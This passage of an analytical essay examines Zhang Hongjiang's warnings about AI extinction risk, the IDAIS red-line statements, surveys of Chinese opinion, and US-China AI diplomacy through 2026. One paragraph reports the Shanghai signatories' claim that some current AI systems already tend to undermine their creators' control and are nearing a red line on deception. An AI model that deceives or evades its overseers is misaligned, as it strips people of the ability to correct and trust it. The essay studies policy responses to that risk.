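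The later dialogues focused more on verification. In Venice the signatories made AI safety as a "global public good" their main theme, though the Oxford statement had already used the phrase. They proposed agreements on emergency preparedness and asked for more research into how to verify developers' and states' safety claims. In Shanghai they wrote that some current systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They wanted red lines that countries could verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. If they were right about the evidence, AI systems were already close to crossing the red line on deception only sixteen months after the Beijing meeting.

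Two months after Shanghai, campaigners took the idea to the UN General Assembly. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* urged governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. BAAI is one of the organisations, and Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan signed as individuals. The campaign's *Individual Signatories* also lists Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai. It is unclear whether Zhang Hongjiang signed.

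The campaign cites the Beijing statement as a precedent but endorses no particular list, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. One of its examples revises the first Beijing line to ban systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This version, which drops the word "assistance", is easier to apply, but it would permit a fully automated laboratory if someone authorised it, which the Beijing wording rules out.

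The Global Call for AI Red Lines also set out steps for meeting its deadline. States were to endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Instead, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with no concrete commitments to regulate AI, as Dawn reported in *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). A UN dialogue in Geneva in July was then supposed to produce a clear set of red lines. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first in the consultations beforehand, but governments ranked building their own capacity above it. The American delegate spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

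By early December 2026 there was no sign of the agreement. The campaign's plan for the end of the year was more modest than its headline demand. It sought a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers to start them. The clearest limit that the United States and China have both accepted is their 2024 commitment that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, which isn't one of the five Beijing red lines. AI companies have gone somewhat further, promising at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define the risks they would consider intolerable, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

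By the time of the London meeting, the dialogue's signatories had stopped using the term "red lines", at least in the text that Tsinghua AIR published. They wrote mainly about people who misuse AI, and warned that within a year groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They proposed thresholds, backed by a legal compact, at which a developer would have to test a model and delay its release. Such a threshold is less absolute than a red line, and officials have something definite to do when a model reaches it. The signatories also reported that controlled studies had found AI substantially more helpful than the internet alone for planning work with viruses. Applying the Beijing red line on weapons requires this kind of measurement, because "substantially" is meaningless without a comparison.

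Zhang still uses the language of 2024, and he has explained why the lines are so hard to enforce. He told Cheng that AI is harder to control than nuclear technology. Nuclear tests and facilities leave physical traces that satellites and seismic monitors can detect, whereas a model is software. A small number of state bodies also carry out most nuclear testing, while many companies are racing to build frontier models. This comparison did include nuclear weapons, since they are what countries mostly test, but Zhang was comparing how easily inspectors could detect a breach, not how much destruction each technology could cause.

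The Oxford signatories proposed that governments monitor large data centres, which was a partial answer to the problem of traces. Monitoring might reveal a big training run, but inspectors would need access to the finished model itself to learn whether it deceives its testers. Zhang accepted that if one country stops, another will catch up, so he wanted countries to build a joint system of supervision instead of trusting any one government or company to restrain itself.

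## What do his remarks show about concern in China?

Zhang's remarks show that a well-connected Chinese executive and investor fears human extinction from AI and is willing to say so at home. They don't show how many Chinese scientists agree with him. They are also poor evidence about the government. Its interest in the subject is growing, but nobody seems to have traced that interest to him.

### How writers cite him

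The Financial Times presented Zhang in June 2024 as a leading Chinese advocate of AI safeguards, but other accounts of Chinese concern give him little or no attention. Wasil and Durgin mention him only as a signatory of the Beijing statement and do not quote him. The July 2026 memo from MIRI, an American institute that argues for international limits on AI, quotes Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists, but not Zhang Hongjiang. The Zhang it quotes is Zhang Jun, who warned in 2023, as ambassador to the United Nations, that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, gives most of the credit for bringing AI safety into Chinese policy to Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Its main text mentions BAAI several times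 but not Zhang Hongjiang.

Other Chinese scientists have spoken more bluntly than Zhang about extinction. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. Even without Zhang's remarks, then, there is evidence that some prominent Chinese scientists are worried. Zhang adds a view from business, since most of the others are academics.

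How much such quotations show about concern in China depends on how they were chosen. Wasil and Durgin began by searching for the Chinese term for AGI and used the results to find further search terms, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They prioritized officials and senior academics who advise officials, and looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They say that their search was not systematic and that they were not trying to describe the debate over how likely the risks are.

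Wasil and Durgin's search counted only expressions of concern about existential risk, so articles by Chinese scientists who rejected the idea would not have qualified. Estimating how common a view is requires knowing how many people reject it as well as how many hold it. Their statement that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars has expressed such concern is therefore an informed impression, not a measurement. Their comparison with the United States has the same weakness, because they searched there in a similar way. Searching this way would turn up shared concern between any two countries that each had a few worried experts.

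Later writers tend to repeat the finding without mentioning the collection's selection rule. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the collection as evidence of concern about AGI, intelligence explosions and loss of control in both countries. The citation is accurate, but a reader who has not seen the collection could easily take this concern for the prevailing view in China.

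### How common is the concern?

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers about human extinction. The closest evidence is mixed.

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, a Chinese survey that an institute for AI ethics and governance posted in March 2023, found that most participants believed strong AI (roughly, AGI) would pose an existential risk to humanity. Most also believed it would assist human development. These views are compatible, and Zhang has expressed both. But an institute devoted to AI ethics may attract respondents who already worry about AI, and the survey predates most of the public warnings by Chinese scientists.

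*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers that point the other way. Participants who knew Chinese research communities described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Such an explosion is very close to what Zhang fears most. One participant, a professor from China, said that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". The interviewers rightly call their international evidence speculative. The professor was partly describing reactions on Weibo, a social media platform whose users are mostly not AI researchers. The professor also said both that people think an explosion is impossible and that they think it is years away, and someone who thinks it is years away may still be worried.

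The largest survey with clear results is of students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) polled 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. The students ranked existential risk third among specific dangers of AI, behind surveillance and misinformation. Some of them will go on to build AI systems, but their answers are weak evidence of what the people who build them now think.

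Singer and colleagues have the best basis for a general judgement, having drawn on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. They too concluded that the people most worried about catastrophic risks hold a minority position in Chinese AI policy. Since then, company leaders have become more willing to discuss the subject. Xiao Qian (2026), a deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Liang Wenfeng, head of the AI company DeepSeek, and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both spoken publicly about AGI, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. This suggests that the subject has become more respectable in Chinese industry, though it does not mean that Liang and Tang expect extinction.

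### Does he mean it?

Some readers doubt that such warnings are sincere. The newsletter Logogram describes it as plausible that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety largely to present themselves as part of a global class of farsighted technologists, especially when their interest is recent and shallow. It is much more skeptical of the claim that they are trying to deceive foreigners. Most of the statements it quotes were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad.

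That reply is based on the record of three other scientists, so it needs to be checked against Zhang's own. Of his two appearances in March 2024, the speech at the China Development Forum fits the reply less well, because the forum addresses foreign guests as well as Chinese officials. A speaker who called there for red lines and international cooperation could expect foreigners to hear. But the forum's organisers serve the central leadership, so it is a risky place to feign a concern that the leadership might dislike. Logogram explains that Chinese intellectuals have considerable freedom on questions that top-level policy has not yet settled. Zhang's speech therefore shows that the subject was permitted in 2024, but not that his hosts agreed with him.

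The panel discussion hosted by The Intellectual is better evidence because it was a domestic event and Zhang mentioned extinction only in passing. Someone trying to impress foreigners would probably have emphasized it more.

Speaking to a Chinese audience removes only part of the suspicion, however, because a speaker can also seek standing at home. Zhang's financial interests don't settle the matter either. He is a partner in a venture capital firm with a stake in ByteDance and gains when AI companies grow, which gives him a reason to play the danger down. But warning that a technology might end humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and an investor can benefit when people believe that. ByteDance could also afford the safety certification he has proposed more easily than a start-up could. The incentive to warn is clearer for Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua computer scientist, who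 is also chief scientist at RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems.

The work of BAAI, the institute he founded, might be better evidence than his speeches. Logogram says that BAAI "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research", whereas the Shanghai AI Laboratory supports one of the largest and best groups in the country. But Singer and colleagues include BAAI among the Chinese institutions that have done substantial work on evaluating the safety of models. They note that Singapore has worked with it on red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, though they add that the quality of these Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear. The two judgements can both be right if BAAI tests models more than it develops new ways to make them safe. BAAI's record is still awkward for Zhang, because he asked the whole field to spend more on safety. However,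 Logogram's criticism was aimed at Huang Tiejun, the present chairman, and it is unclear how much say Zhang still has over BAAI's budget.

Zhang is probably sincere. He has repeated the warning to Chinese and foreign listeners for nearly three years, and has changed his emphasis as systems changed, which people repeating a fashionable view seldom do. He does less well on Logogram's test of how recent the interest is. In 2015 Huang was already writing about machines that might surpass the human brain, while Zhang's first known warning about extinction was the Oxford statement of October 2023.

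### State policy and loss of control

Scientists' views should be distinguished from state policy, even when the same people are involved in both. In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. (MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, probably because it confused this with the date of the Carnegie study.) At the launch, CnAISDA presented a document that called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

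Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA has dedicated staff, research teams or its own budget, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and has had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad, and its website seems to exist only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. Such details support a sceptical view, which Singer and colleagues partly accept. They think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions, but that the experts who built it are genuinely worried.

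In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had raised it as a risk of future technologies in general.

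Arcesati cautions that in Chinese policy, "controllable" technology can mean technology that is politically obedient, secure against hackers or made in China. She sees no clear sign that the leadership worries about alignment in the sense that safety researchers do, though she notes that Xi distinguished "inherent" risks of AI from "secondary" ones, and inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, attributes the change in tone to Chinese models approaching the frontier. While they lagged behind, their safety seemed a distant problem to Chinese leaders. She leaves open whether the new tone is "strategic or opportunistic".

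Official documents are ambiguous too, partly because 安全 means both safety and security. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 standard from the national cybersecurity standards committee that told AI providers to be cautious about any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The same standard told providers to suspend a user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row, or five times in a day. It could therefore be read as a measure for AI safety or for censorship. The more general official guide, the AI Safety Governance Framework, has since reached version 3.0.

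None of these accounts credits Zhang with influence on the association, the speech or the standard. The Carnegie study comes closest to crediting IDAIS, treating the Oxford statement as one of several events that drew Chinese experts into international discussion. It also suggests that the people behind CnAISDA, including Yao and Xue, may be influencing the leadership. It finds the first hint of a Chinese safety institute at BAAI's conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher, spoke. Zhang founded BAAI, but this doesn't connect the idea to anything he said. Xi's speech came 28 months after the Beijing red lines, but the order of events is not evidence of influence, and the progress of Chinese models would explain the speech just as well.

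### The talks between the two governments

In May 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI. According to Xiao, the previous official round was two years earlier, under President Joe Biden. The decision need not mean that both sides fear the same thing. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued such talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

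The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Before the November meeting, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models.

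Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The news aggregator BigGo Finance reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement covers far more than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, but it is weaker, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

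In her article on the talks, Xiao mentions IDAIS only as one of the places where experts already discuss many of the technical questions about misuse. She argues that the main obstacles are political. She presents the dialogues as something the governments could draw on, but does not say that the dialogues brought the governments together.

In September the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's report of the same visit used "artificial intelligence". This fits the argument in Dong's *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that countries now compete to define the risks of AI. In Dong's account, the American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models makes American companies both the source of the danger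 and essential partners in controlling it. Europe prefers to talk about ethics, where it can build on its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance of the subject.

Zhang doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because he talks about extinction, which Dong treats as the American theme, but has also signed statements that call AI safety a global public good. The argument is more useful for explaining why others cite him. An American who wants a treaty can point to Zhang as a sign that China would cooperate, and a Chinese official can point to him as a sign that China is a responsible power. Both could do so even if most Chinese AI researchers thought he was wrong.
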